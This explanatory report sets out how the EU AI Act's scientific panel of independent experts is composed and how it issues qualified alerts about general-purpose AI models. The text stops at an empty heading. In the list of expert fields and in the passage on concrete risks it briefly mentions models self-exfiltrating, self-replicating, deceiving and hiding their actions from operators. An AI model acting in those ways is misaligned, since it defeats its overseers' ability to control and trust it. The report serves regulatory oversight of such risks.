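# The EU AI Act's Scientific Panel of Independent Experts and Its Qualified Alerts

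## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and who enforces them

The scientific panel of independent experts is a group of 60 specialists who advise the European Commission and national regulators on the AI models that underlie products such as ChatGPT. The European Union created it under the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, and the Commission appointed the first members on 1 June 2026. The panel's distinctive power is to issue qualified alerts, which are reasoned warnings to the Commission that a model may pose a risk across the EU or may belong in the class of models with the strictest duties. The panel cannot order companies to do anything, so the effect of an alert depends on what the Act requires of companies and who can enforce it.

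Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning working products, and grades them by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, then high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, then two lower levels of risk. This grading works poorly for large language models, because the same model may draft emails in one product and screen job applicants in another. Legislators therefore wrote a separate chapter for models, with duties for the companies that make them.

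### Models, providers and systemic risk

The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The usual example, which also appears in the Commission's answers to common questions about the Act, is a large generative model that produces text, audio, images or video. The language model behind ChatGPT fits this definition, while ChatGPT itself, including the chat window and everything else a user sees, is an AI system that contains the model.

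A provider is the company or public body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, for money or free. OpenAI is the provider of its GPT models. A firm that builds and sells a legal research tool based on one of those models is the provider of an AI system, but OpenAI keeps the duties for the model. Article 2, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any company that places a model on the EU market, including those from outside the EU.

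The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But providers of the most capable models must also assess risks that stem from a model's development, so the distinction between models in development and models on the market is less clear than the definition suggests.

Systemic risk, the narrowest of these terms, means a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant effect on the EU market. The effect can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products that developers build on it. A model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software would pose such a risk,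 since any product with access to the model might pass that ability on to its users.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a stronger model appears. Serious harm from a widely used model that lacks these capabilities is therefore not a systemic risk under the Act, however many people it affects. The panel can still send an alert about such a model, because one of the two grounds for an alert is a concrete risk at EU level from any general-purpose AI model.

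### Two tiers of duty

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has basic duties, mostly about paperwork and copyright. *Article 53*, in the Commission's edition of the Act, requires the provider to keep technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for that documentation, and so can national authorities. The provider must also give companies that want to build on the model documents explaining its abilities and limits. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

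Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights public can skip both sets of documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. A provider from outside the EU must in principle appoint a representative inside it, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

Providers of systemic-risk models, the most capable class, have safety duties on top of these. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced by RGPD, they must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, and track and report serious incidents. Hogan Lovells adds adequate cybersecurity to these duties, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under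 the AI Act* also lists notifying the Commission that the model exists. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models.

In both tiers, the provider writes the documentation, chooses and runs the tests, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Providers may follow a code of practice to show that they comply, at least until a formal European standard exists. Those that don't follow the code must show the Commission another adequate means of complying. A regulator therefore mainly reads and questions other people's safety work, and to do that well it needs staff or advisers who could have done the work themselves.

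A model can enter the systemic-risk class in two ways. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, which *Article 51* presumes when the total computation used to train the model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission's explanation of this threshold in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros. The second is a Commission decision, which can follow a qualified alert, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact under the criteria in Annex XIII.

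### Who does what

The AI Office has no legal identity of its own. Article 3 defines it as a function of the Commission, and every mention of the AI Office in the Act legally means the Commission. An alert from the panel to the AI Office therefore goes to the EU's executive, which also has industrial and trade policies to pursue.

Recital 31 of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law formally named *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirms that the Commission has exclusive authority over general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents and information from a provider, evaluate a model, and request corrective measures. Under *Article 101*, it can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission can impose a fine for breaching the duties,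 giving a misleading answer to a request for information, or refusing access to a model. It must first show the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

The Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision from models to many AI systems. The office now supervises a system if the same company or corporate group makes both the system and the model it is built on, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and regulated products. It also supervises AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the office, but subject to the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee a particular sum or number of staff.

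*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places the panel alongside the AI Board and the advisory forum as one of three advisory bodies. The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states. One of them chairs it and the AI Office acts as its secretariat, according to the governance chapter reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Board's opinions carry some legal weight. For instance, the Commission must take "utmost account" of them when it judges whether a code of practice is adequate. The advisory forum represents stakeholders such as industry and civil society. The scientific panel is meant to involve the scientific community, according to recital 148 of the Act, as reproduced by Springlex.

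National authorities handle most of the rest of the Act. The most important here are the market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems on the market comply. They cannot open a case against a provider over its duties for a general-purpose model. They can ask the AI Office to look into a system under its supervision and ask the panel's experts for help with their own enforcement work.

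Of these bodies, only the Commission can force a provider to change a model. The panel's influence on companies therefore depends almost entirely on the Commission's willingness to act.

### When the rules took effect

The Act became law in stages, and the duties for models arrived a year before the means to enforce them.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
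| 2 August 2025 | Duties for model providers begin to apply, as do the rules on the AI Board, the forum and the panel |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission appoints the panel and the advisory forum |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over models, including fines, begin to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

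Legislators deliberately left a gap between duties and enforcement. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a law firm's copy of the original timetable, shows that they brought the chapter on models forward to August 2025 but held back the article on fines. They also kept the general start date of 2 August 2026 for the chapter that contains the Commission's investigative powers and Article 90, the legal basis for qualified alerts. So the panel's members took office two months before the alert power applied.

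The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, lists the duties for model providers and the AI Office's enforcement powers among the parts that kept their dates. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, mainly because standards for high-risk systems were late. The European Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and it entered into force six days before the August deadline.

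### Why legislators wanted outside scientists

The Act explains why the panel exists in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles that explain their purpose and guide their interpretation. Recital 151 presents the panel as support for the AI Office's monitoring of general-purpose AI models. It calls for experts with "up-to-date scientific or technical expertise" who work impartially and keep what they learn confidential. It also provides for member states to draw on the same pool of experts, because their own regulators may lack the capacity to enforce the Act.

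Under Recital 163, the panel should be able to send an alert when it has reason to suspect a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or when a model seems to meet the criteria for the systemic-risk class. The recital also provides a way for the panel to ask the Commission to obtain documents or information from a provider, since the experts would otherwise have to rely largely on what companies publish.

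Neither recital explains the reasoning at length, but it is fairly easy to reconstruct. Model providers test their own models and know far more about them than the Commission does. Outside researchers who work on these models every day may notice a problem before officials do. A formal alert gives them a recognised way to report it to the one authority that can act, without waiting to be asked. Recital 163 states that alerts will "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but the operative rule only permits the Commission to use its powers.

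The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not mention general-purpose models, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal introduction to the Act. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. By then the Act was well advanced, and negotiators had to fit rules for models into a law about products.

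Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in December 2023 that included a scientific panel to advise the AI Office on these models. The full alert power appears in Article 68h of the text that Coreper, the committee of member states' envoys in Brussels, endorsed on 2 February 2024. That article included both grounds for an alert and left the Commission free to decide how to respond. It became Article 90 in the final Act. The Act left much of the detail of the panel's composition and procedures to a later measure, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454.

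## How the panel was set up and who sits on it

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, adopted on 7 March 2025, formally established the panel, capped it at 60 members and set the rules for choosing them. The European Commission appointed the first members almost fifteen months later.

### Fifteen months from regulation to panel

On 16 June 2025, the European Commission published *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, which invited applications until 14 September. Hundreds of people applied, according to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) by Kai Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament and took part in the technical negotiations on the AI Act. The Commission named the members on 1 June 2026, eight and a half months after applications closed.

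By then the duties for model providers had applied for ten months. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would rely on the panel's qualified alerts to monitor models until its own enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Commission believed the AI Office could act on alerts from August 2025, a year before Article 90 formally applied, but for ten of those twelve months there was no panel to send them. Bertuzzi also described the arrangement as key to persuading companies to adopt the voluntary code of practice, so the delay weakened one of the few pressures on them that year.

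The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), which announced the appointments, does not explain the delay. The advisory forum was also late. Its call for members closed in September 2025, as the panel's did, and the Commission appointed both bodies on the same day. In April 2026, 30 organisations complained in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* that the AI Office had not given enough information about the forum's timetable despite several requests. Both bodies were equally late, so the cause was probably in the Commission's own process rather than a difficulty specific to the panel, such as finding a qualified expert from every country.

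### Who could apply

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience. They also needed professional experience and a proven scientific impact on AI research or the study of AI's effects, and they had to be independent of AI providers. Each sent a statement of motivation, a CV and a declaration of interests. They could add a statement from a national public authority vouching for their expertise, which let governments back particular candidates.

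Every applicant had to show expertise in at least one of eight fields:

- evaluation of what models can do, what they tend to do and what effects they have, including "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people perform a task;
- methods of risk assessment, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use;
- technical safeguards and good practice, such as safety training, filters, watermarks and procedures for responding to incidents;
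- risks from misuse and deployment, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to mass manipulation, discrimination and loss of control;
- offensive cyber risks, such as models that find and exploit software flaws or run attacks on their own;
- cybersecurity at the companies that make the models, including theft of model weights and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of the company's systems;
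- emergent risks, which arise from a model's own tendencies or new abilities, such as deception, self-replication or improving itself;
- measurement of training compute, including ways to verify what companies report.

This list is narrower than the law required. The Implementing Regulation also allows for specialists in applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality, but the Commission focused the first call on general-purpose models because the rules for them were taking effect. A researcher on discrimination could still qualify, as could someone whose only expertise is securing data centres. The Commission had to meet exact numbers on nationality, but neither the regulation nor the call reserves seats for any field, so it had only a general duty to cover the relevant expertise.

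The Commission had to aim for gender balance "to the extent possible". When two candidates were equally qualified, it had to prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. This rule sets no minimum share for women or men.

Members serve for two years, so the first term runs until about June 2028. The Implementing Regulation allows terms to be renewed without limit. Applicants who met the criteria but did not get a seat went onto a reserve list, which is valid for the same two years. The Commission can use that list to replace members who leave or whom it dismisses, and it must try to preserve the mix of expertise, nationality and gender.

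### The nationality rule

The regulation gives one to three seats to nationals of each of 30 countries. These are the 27 EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and also take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). Switzerland belongs to EFTA but not to the EEA, so it falls outside the rule. (Zenner wrongly counts it among the countries with guaranteed seats.)

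Giving each of the 30 countries one seat fills half of a 60-member panel. A separate rule reserves at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48, for nationals of these countries, so at least 18 more seats must go to them and at most 12 can go to everyone else. The limit of three per country stops a country with many strong researchers, such as Germany or France, from getting a fourth seat. It never prevents the Commission from reaching 48, because it would allow up to 90 members from the 30 countries.

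The Commission need not follow the one-to-three rule if no applicant from a country meets the criteria, or if following it would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. As the article is worded, both exceptions seem to apply to the maximum as well as the minimum, but according to a recital, the maximum of three is fixed "in any event". The Commission never had to settle the point, because it appointed no more than three people from any country.

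The European Commission publishes the members' names and nationalities, which give the following distribution.

| Members per country | Countries and members | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | Belgium (Maarten Herbosch, Nicolas Moës, Karl Tuyls); France (Céline Castets-Renard, Raja Chatila, Tom David); Germany (Mario Fritz, Marius Hobbhahn, Judith Simon); Italy (Alessandro Abate, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Walter Quattrociocchi); Poland (Sebastian Cygert, Jakub Growiec, Katarzyna Wac); Spain (Javier Del Ser, Asunción Gómez-Pérez, José Hernández-Orallo); Sweden (Markus Anderljung, Fredrik Heintz, Hjalmar Wijk) | 21 |
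| Two | Austria (Matthias Samwald, Charlotte Stix); Czechia (Jana Nowaková, Ivan Zelinka); Finland (Merja Mattila, Anna Katariina Wisakanto); Lithuania (Kamilė Lukošiūtė, Mantas Mazeika); Netherlands (Maarten de Rijke, Nandi Schoots); Romania (Roxana Radu, Bianca Vieru) | 12 |
| One | Bulgaria (Veselka Boeva); Croatia (Daniel Paleka); Cyprus (Charalambos Menelaou); Denmark (Dan Saattrup Smart); Estonia (Janika Leoste); Greece (Haralambos Mouratidis); Hungary (Alexandra Abbas); Iceland (Halldóra Mogensen); Ireland (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh); Latvia (Anastasija Nikiforova); Luxembourg (Michèle Finck); Malta (Jean Gové); Norway (Julia Mykhailiuk); Portugal (Claudio Mayrink Verdun); Slovakia (Ivana Budinská); Slovenia (Emilija Stojmenova Duh) | 16 |
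| Outside the EU and EEA (one or two) | Australia (Cassidy Nelson); Canada (Yoshua Bengio, Jassi Pannu); China (Zhijing Jin); Egypt (Sahar Abdelnabi); Switzerland (Vincent Lenders); Ukraine (Maksym Andriushchenko); United Kingdom (Adam Gleave, Jacob Hilton); United States (Miles Brundage, Michael Chen) | 11 |

Nationals of the 30 countries hold 49 seats, one more than the minimum, and nationals of other countries hold 11. All 27 member states have at least one member, and seven have the maximum of three. Liechtenstein is the only one of the 30 without a member. It has about 40,000 inhabitants, so the most likely reason is a lack of qualified applicants.

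### Where the members work

According to the European Commission, most members work in academia, and the rest work for organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. The best-known member is probably Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, lists ten of the panel's 60 experts as its members. Most of their employers are universities, including Amsterdam, Linköping and Oxford. Several of the ten also work at research institutes, such as Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and Poland's NASK National Research Institute. Matthias Samwald comes from a medical school, MedUni Vienna (*Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel*, 2026). Mantas Mazeika is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026).

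The quotas are based on nationality, which does not reliably show where a member works. Three current University of Cambridge academics sit on the panel, all from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (counted towards Ireland), Lorenzo Pacchiardi (Italy) and José Hernández-Orallo (Spain). Alessandro Abate, at Oxford, also counts towards Italy, and Mazeika counts towards Lithuania. So at least five of the 49 members from the EU and EEA work for British or American institutions.

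Three of the 11 members from outside the EU and EEA have posts at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany: Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin, who also works at the University of Toronto. This institute and Cambridge together have six members, a tenth of the panel, each of a different nationality. The rules don't limit how many members can come from one institution.

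The Commission does not give a number of members for each of the eight fields. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a meeting in Brussels on 23 November 2026, the panel's first in person. Members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. Most of this work requires detailed knowledge of frontier models, which is why the quotas were controversial.

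### Do the quotas cost expertise?

Zenner argued against the country quotas in October 2025, while the Commission was still choosing members. Because the study of advanced AI is young, Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have someone fully prepared for the job. Zenner said earlier European expert groups had consisted of generalists who were close to public administration but not to the technology, with mixed results. Zenner wanted people who had tested frontier models from outside the companies that develop them, including some in their 20s and 30s, and urged the Commission to use the exceptions to the quotas. The Commission eventually appointed members from both Malta and Cyprus. It may have used an exception to the minimum for Liechtenstein, but not for any other country.

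A qualified alert needs a majority of the panel, and every member has an equal vote. A weak appointment would therefore matter, because a member who cannot follow the technical evidence would still help decide whether to issue an alert.

One argument for the quotas is that the Implementing Regulation might not have passed without them. It needed the member states' approval, and Zenner reports that they used this to press for national seats. The AI Act itself also requires fair geographical representation, so the Commission could not have just ranked applicants and taken the top 60. And national authorities can ask the panel for help, which may come more easily from someone who knows the country's language and institutions.

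The panel's working method also limits the damage a weak appointment can do. For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It chooses them for their expertise and availability, and nationality is not a listed criterion. The Commission can therefore give technical work to specialists even if some of the panel's 60 members are generalists.

The guarantee of one seat per country can only have decided seats in the 16 countries with a single member, about a quarter of the panel. It probably decided far fewer, since some of those members would have been chosen anyway. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who holds Ireland's only seat and chairs the panel, is probably one of them. The four-fifths rule doesn't seem to have kept anyone out directly, since the Commission filled only 11 of the 12 seats open to other nationals, though it may have wanted to leave room for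 replacements. The limit of three per country may have kept out more strong candidates, because seven countries reached it and some of them probably had a strong fourth.

The ELLIS list offers a little evidence that the quotas changed who got in. Seven of the ten people on it are EU nationals, and all seven come from countries with two or three seats. But the list is weak evidence about quality, because belonging to a machine-learning network is not a test of knowledge about frontier risks, and Ó hÉigeartaigh isn't on it. The quotas probably reduced the panel's technical depth somewhat, but less than Zenner feared. Measuring the effect would require comparing the panel's members with the people on the reserve list.

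### The chair and the secretariat

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës, from Belgium, is vice-chair. The members recommend candidates for both posts by a simple majority, and the European Commission makes the appointments. The Commission reports that the members nominated the pair. Both posts last for the panel's two-year term, and holders can serve one further term. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the two taking part as chair and vice-chair in an advisory forum meeting on 16 November 2026.

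The chair has more influence than direct power. The Commission must consult the chair before it appoints a rapporteur or contributors. If at least three members request it, the chair may also ask for a hearing for the panel to gather evidence from outside groups. The Commission must publish the names of those who took part in the hearing and its conclusions.

The secretariat, run jointly by the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provides day-to-day support. It identifies and manages conflicts of interest, processes requests from national authorities and checks that the panel follows its own procedures. Under the Implementing Regulation, the secretariat also proposes the rules of procedure, and the panel can adopt them only with the secretariat's agreement. These rules cover voting, including votes by "silence procedure", in which a proposal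 normally passes unless someone objects by a deadline.

Commission staff therefore take part in nearly every step of the panel's routine work. But members can decide at any time to prepare a qualified alert, without waiting for the Commission to assign it.

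## What a qualified alert is and how one is issued

*Article 90*, as published by the European Commission, allows the panel to send the AI Office a qualified alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. According to *Recital 113*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, the classification ground exists so that the AI Office learns of models it didn't know might belong in this class, which is the strictest. The risk ground covers more situations, and its wording is harder to interpret.

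### How much the panel has to show

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. The panel needs facts that support its suspicion, because an alert must be "duly reasoned", but it doesn't have to prove that a model has caused harm, or even that harm is more likely than not.

The Commission must often meet a higher standard to act against a provider. Under *Article 93*, it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets the procedure for fines and evaluations, allows interim measures in urgent cases, but only if the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. An alert needs less evidence because it is only a request for the AI Office to take a closer look.

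Article 90 lists three things that every alert must contain:

- a point of contact at the model's provider;
- a description of the facts and the panel's reasons;
- anything else the panel considers relevant, including information it gathered on its own initiative.

Panel members can rely on their own experiments as well as published research. They don't have to propose a remedy or quantify the risk.

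The item on contact details refers to the provider of a model "with systemic risk", although both grounds can apply to models that have not been classified that way. This is almost certainly loose drafting, because a literal reading would defeat the classification ground, which exists to find such models.

The panel also has no duty to send an alert, even if all 60 members share the suspicion, because Article 90 provides only that it "may" do so.

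### What counts as a concrete identifiable risk at Union level

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a dangerous ability is only part of a risk. If a model can design a toxin, the panel still has to consider how likely someone is to use it for that and how many people the toxin could hurt.

The Act does not define "concrete", but in ordinary usage a concrete risk is one that rests on particular facts about a particular model. A general worry that larger models behave less predictably would not qualify, but a test in which one model hid its actions from its operators might, if the panel could explain how that behaviour would lead to harm. For a risk to be "identifiable", the panel must be able to say which model creates it, what could go wrong and who would be harmed. The recital on alerts joins the two words with "and", so a risk probably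 has to be both.

This wording makes the ground narrower than the debate about advanced AI might suggest. Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the Act uses systemic risk less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for uncertainty about general-purpose models. A panel member worried mainly because nobody understands a new model has a good reason for research, but probably not yet for an alert on the risk ground.

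The Act does not define "at Union level" either. One of its tests for a "widespread infringement" is harm to people in at least two member states other than the one where the conduct took place, but the risk ground sets no minimum number of countries. Most large models are available across the EU, so the panel will usually find this requirement easy to satisfy. It would be harder to satisfy for a model that only Estonian public bodies use, unless the harm could spread to other countries.

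It is also unclear whether the risk must be systemic in the Act's narrow sense, which ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The title of Article 90 and the panel's list of tasks in Article 68 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) both refer to "systemic risks". But the risk ground omits the word "systemic" and applies to any general-purpose AI model, whereas Article 93 uses the full phrase "systemic risk at Union level". The wider reading, that the risk need not be systemic in this sense, fits the text better, although the provider of an ordinary model could reasonably argue against it.

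### Three invented cases

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that writes, codes and analyses images, so that anyone can download and run it. A university team then shows that the model can break into the patient-record software used by hospitals in nine EU countries, without human help. This would probably be enough for an alert, because the team has demonstrated the ability, the likely targets are known, and the harm could occur in many countries. The panel would still have to consider how probable the harm is. If several older open models can do this equally well, the new one adds little risk and the case for an alert is weaker.

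The panel might have no power to send an alert about a specialist model, such as one that can only work with proteins, even if it had strong evidence of danger, because both grounds for an alert require a general-purpose AI model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines ESM3, a biology model, and the danger that releasing such models could make bioweapons easier to develop. It concludes that the Act's wording and the Commission's guidelines seem to leave ESM3 outside the duties that could restrict access, because those duties apply only to systemic-risk models and ESM3 apparently can't be one.

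Suppose banks run trading agents on models from six providers. Each model performs sensibly in tests, but all six learned from similar data. In a bad week, all six models recommend selling the same government bonds, and a small fall in prices becomes a crash. The risk is serious and affects the whole EU, but Article 90 requires that "a" general-purpose AI model poses it. Removing any one of the six would change little, so the panel would struggle to show that any particular model is responsible.

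The panel could send six alerts, but each would have to be justified on its own. That would change if one model powered most of the agents, since that model's behaviour could cause a crash by itself. The gap may surprise readers who know the term "systemic risk" from finance, where it often means this kind of failure across connected institutions. The panel can still raise the issue as ordinary advice. At the panel's November 2026 meeting, the AI Office invited members to suggest topics for future work, according to the European Commission.

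In the last case, a Spanish company builds a chatbot on another firm's model and sells it to clinics in 12 countries, where it advises nurses on drug doses. A bug in the company's own software sometimes loads the wrong patient's weight, so the chatbot recommends dangerous doses. The risk is concrete, identifiable and spread across the EU, but it comes from the product rather than the model. The model calculates correctly from the wrong weight, and it would not create this risk in another product. The case is therefore a matter for the market surveillance authorities.

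An alert would become possible if investigators found that the model itself invents a weight whenever the figure is missing, because other products built on it would have the same fault. From outside, a fault in the model could look identical to a fault in one product, and the records that would distinguish them belong to the companies. So the panel may find the risk ground hardest to apply when a problem first appears in a single product.

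### From a member's suspicion to a vote

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation sets no minimum number of members needed to start work on an alert. If panel members ask for a hearing first, the Commission must publish the hearing's conclusions, so the provider could learn of the members' concerns before any vote.

Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are apparently not paid for it. The Implementing Regulation provides fees for rapporteurs and contributors only when the AI Office has requested the task. Most members have other jobs, so this gives them a financial reason to spend their limited panel time on the Commission's requests.

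The draft then needs the approval of "at least a simple majority of the members". The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs 31 votes in favour, however many members take part. Abstaining or not voting has the same effect as voting no.

| Members who vote | Votes needed | Share of votes cast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 31 | 52% |
| 50 | 31 | 62% |
| 40 | 31 | 78% |
| 31 | 31 | 100% |
| 30 or fewer | 31 | an alert cannot pass |

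Conflicts of interest could make the threshold harder to reach, because the Implementing Regulation does not remove recused members from the total. If six members stepped aside because of ties to the provider, 31 of the remaining 54, or 57%, would still need to vote in favour.

The panel's rules of procedure could reduce the problem of absences by allowing votes on alerts by silence procedure. This would help much less with disputed alerts than with unopposed ones, since an objection would normally force an ordinary vote. A provider might also argue that silence is not a decision by 31 members. The rules can add detail to the alert procedure, but they can't lower the threshold, because the Implementing Regulation sets a simple majority as the minimum.

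The panel does not appear to have adopted its rules of procedure yet. The Commission must publish them. Its page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, has the members' declarations but not the rules, and its report on the 23 November meeting doesn't mention them. Uuk reports that the advisory forum, which is just as new, adopted its own rules on 16 November. Without published rules, outsiders can't tell how long a vote on an alert would stay open or whether members could vote remotely.

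### Two weeks at the AI Office

After a successful vote, the panel sends the alert and its evidence through a secure interface that the AI Office must provide. The panel can also use the interface to correct, change or withdraw an alert. The Implementing Regulation does not settle whether a major change needs a new vote.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to assess it and decide whether to use its powers. It can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the answer arrives. On a literal reading, the full two weeks then start again.

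For example, suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 March and the AI Office asks a question on 12 March. If the panel answers on 26 March, the new deadline for the AI Office's decision is 9 April, more than five weeks after the alert. There is no limit on the number of such questions, so the AI Office could delay its decision for a long time if it wanted to. The panel can shorten the process by sending a thorough file and replying quickly.

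The text is also unclear about who should reply. It refers to "the requesting member", but an alert comes from the panel as a whole. The drafters probably copied the phrase from the article on the panel's requests for information, where it makes sense because one rapporteur submits the request.

### What can follow an alert

If the AI Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board. The secretariat then consults the panel's chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures. The panel has no further role in the case if the AI Office decides not to act.

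Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the Commission's powers over models as an escalating sequence, from information requests to evaluations to measures. Article 93 allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure, "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative;
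- steps to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores one of these requests. Withdrawal has the fewest written conditions, although it is the most severe measure. Mitigation requires an evaluation first, while withdrawal requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate. If the provider challenged a withdrawal in court, the Commission would have to justify it, and it would be hard to show that withdrawal was necessary without testing the model.

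Before it requests anything from a provider, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with it. During these talks, a provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and then close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its conduct, without a finding that it broke the law. This could be the most likely outcome for many alerts, since the provider avoids a formal finding and the Commission gets a faster result.

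The AI Office has less power to follow up an alert about an ordinary general-purpose model. *Article 92* allows it to evaluate a model for systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert on the risk ground, but only if the model is a systemic-risk model. It can evaluate other models only to check whether the provider is meeting its duties, which mostly concern paperwork and copyright, and only if the information it has requested is insufficient. So the panel can report a concrete danger from an ordinary model, but the Commission may have to designate it as a systemic-risk model before it can investigate that danger properly.

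The interim measures in the July 2026 regulation are the quickest response to an urgent risk. They include stopping a provider from making a model available. But they require both an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage, and an alert might provide evidence only of the risk. A provider could follow every rule and still release a dangerous model, particularly if the danger was hard to foresee.

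Even a recall might achieve little for an open-weight model, because the Commission can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. It could still make the provider stop distributing the weights, which would slow the model's spread.

None of these steps is automatic. The Commission can also use these powers without an alert, and in autumn 2026 it sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic without reporting one. An alert adds a duty for the AI Office to assess the panel's evidence and reach a decision.

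### Closing an alert without giving reasons

If the AI Office decides not to use its powers, it must close the alert, but Article 19 of the Implementing Regulation does not require it to explain why. The regulation does require the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help (Article 14) or the panel's request for information (Article 16).

The difference could be deliberate, since the three articles share much of their wording, including the two-week deadline, but the drafters left the sentence about reasons out of Article 19. It could also be an oversight, since Article 19 contains the misplaced reference to a "requesting member". EU institutions have a general duty to give reasons for their decisions, but it's unclear whether an advisory body could rely on that duty when the Commission closes its alert.

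The AI Office can still give reasons for closing an alert, and it would be sensible to do so, because panel members would otherwise have to guess what was missing. For example, if the Office explained that it had closed an alert about a model's cyber abilities because the evidence came from a single laboratory, the panel could ask a second laboratory to repeat the test and then send a new alert.

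The AI Board may never learn of an alert that the AI Office closes without action, because the Office must inform the Board only before acting on one. The Office must, however, regularly report to the Board on the panel's requests for information, including those it refuses. Alerts seem to warrant the stricter reporting duty, because each has the support of a majority of the panel, while a request for information needs only a third. If a business that builds on a model complains to the Commission and the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the business's views before closing the proceedings. The panel has no such right when the AI Office closes an alert, although that happens at an earlier stage.

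### Do alerts have to be public?

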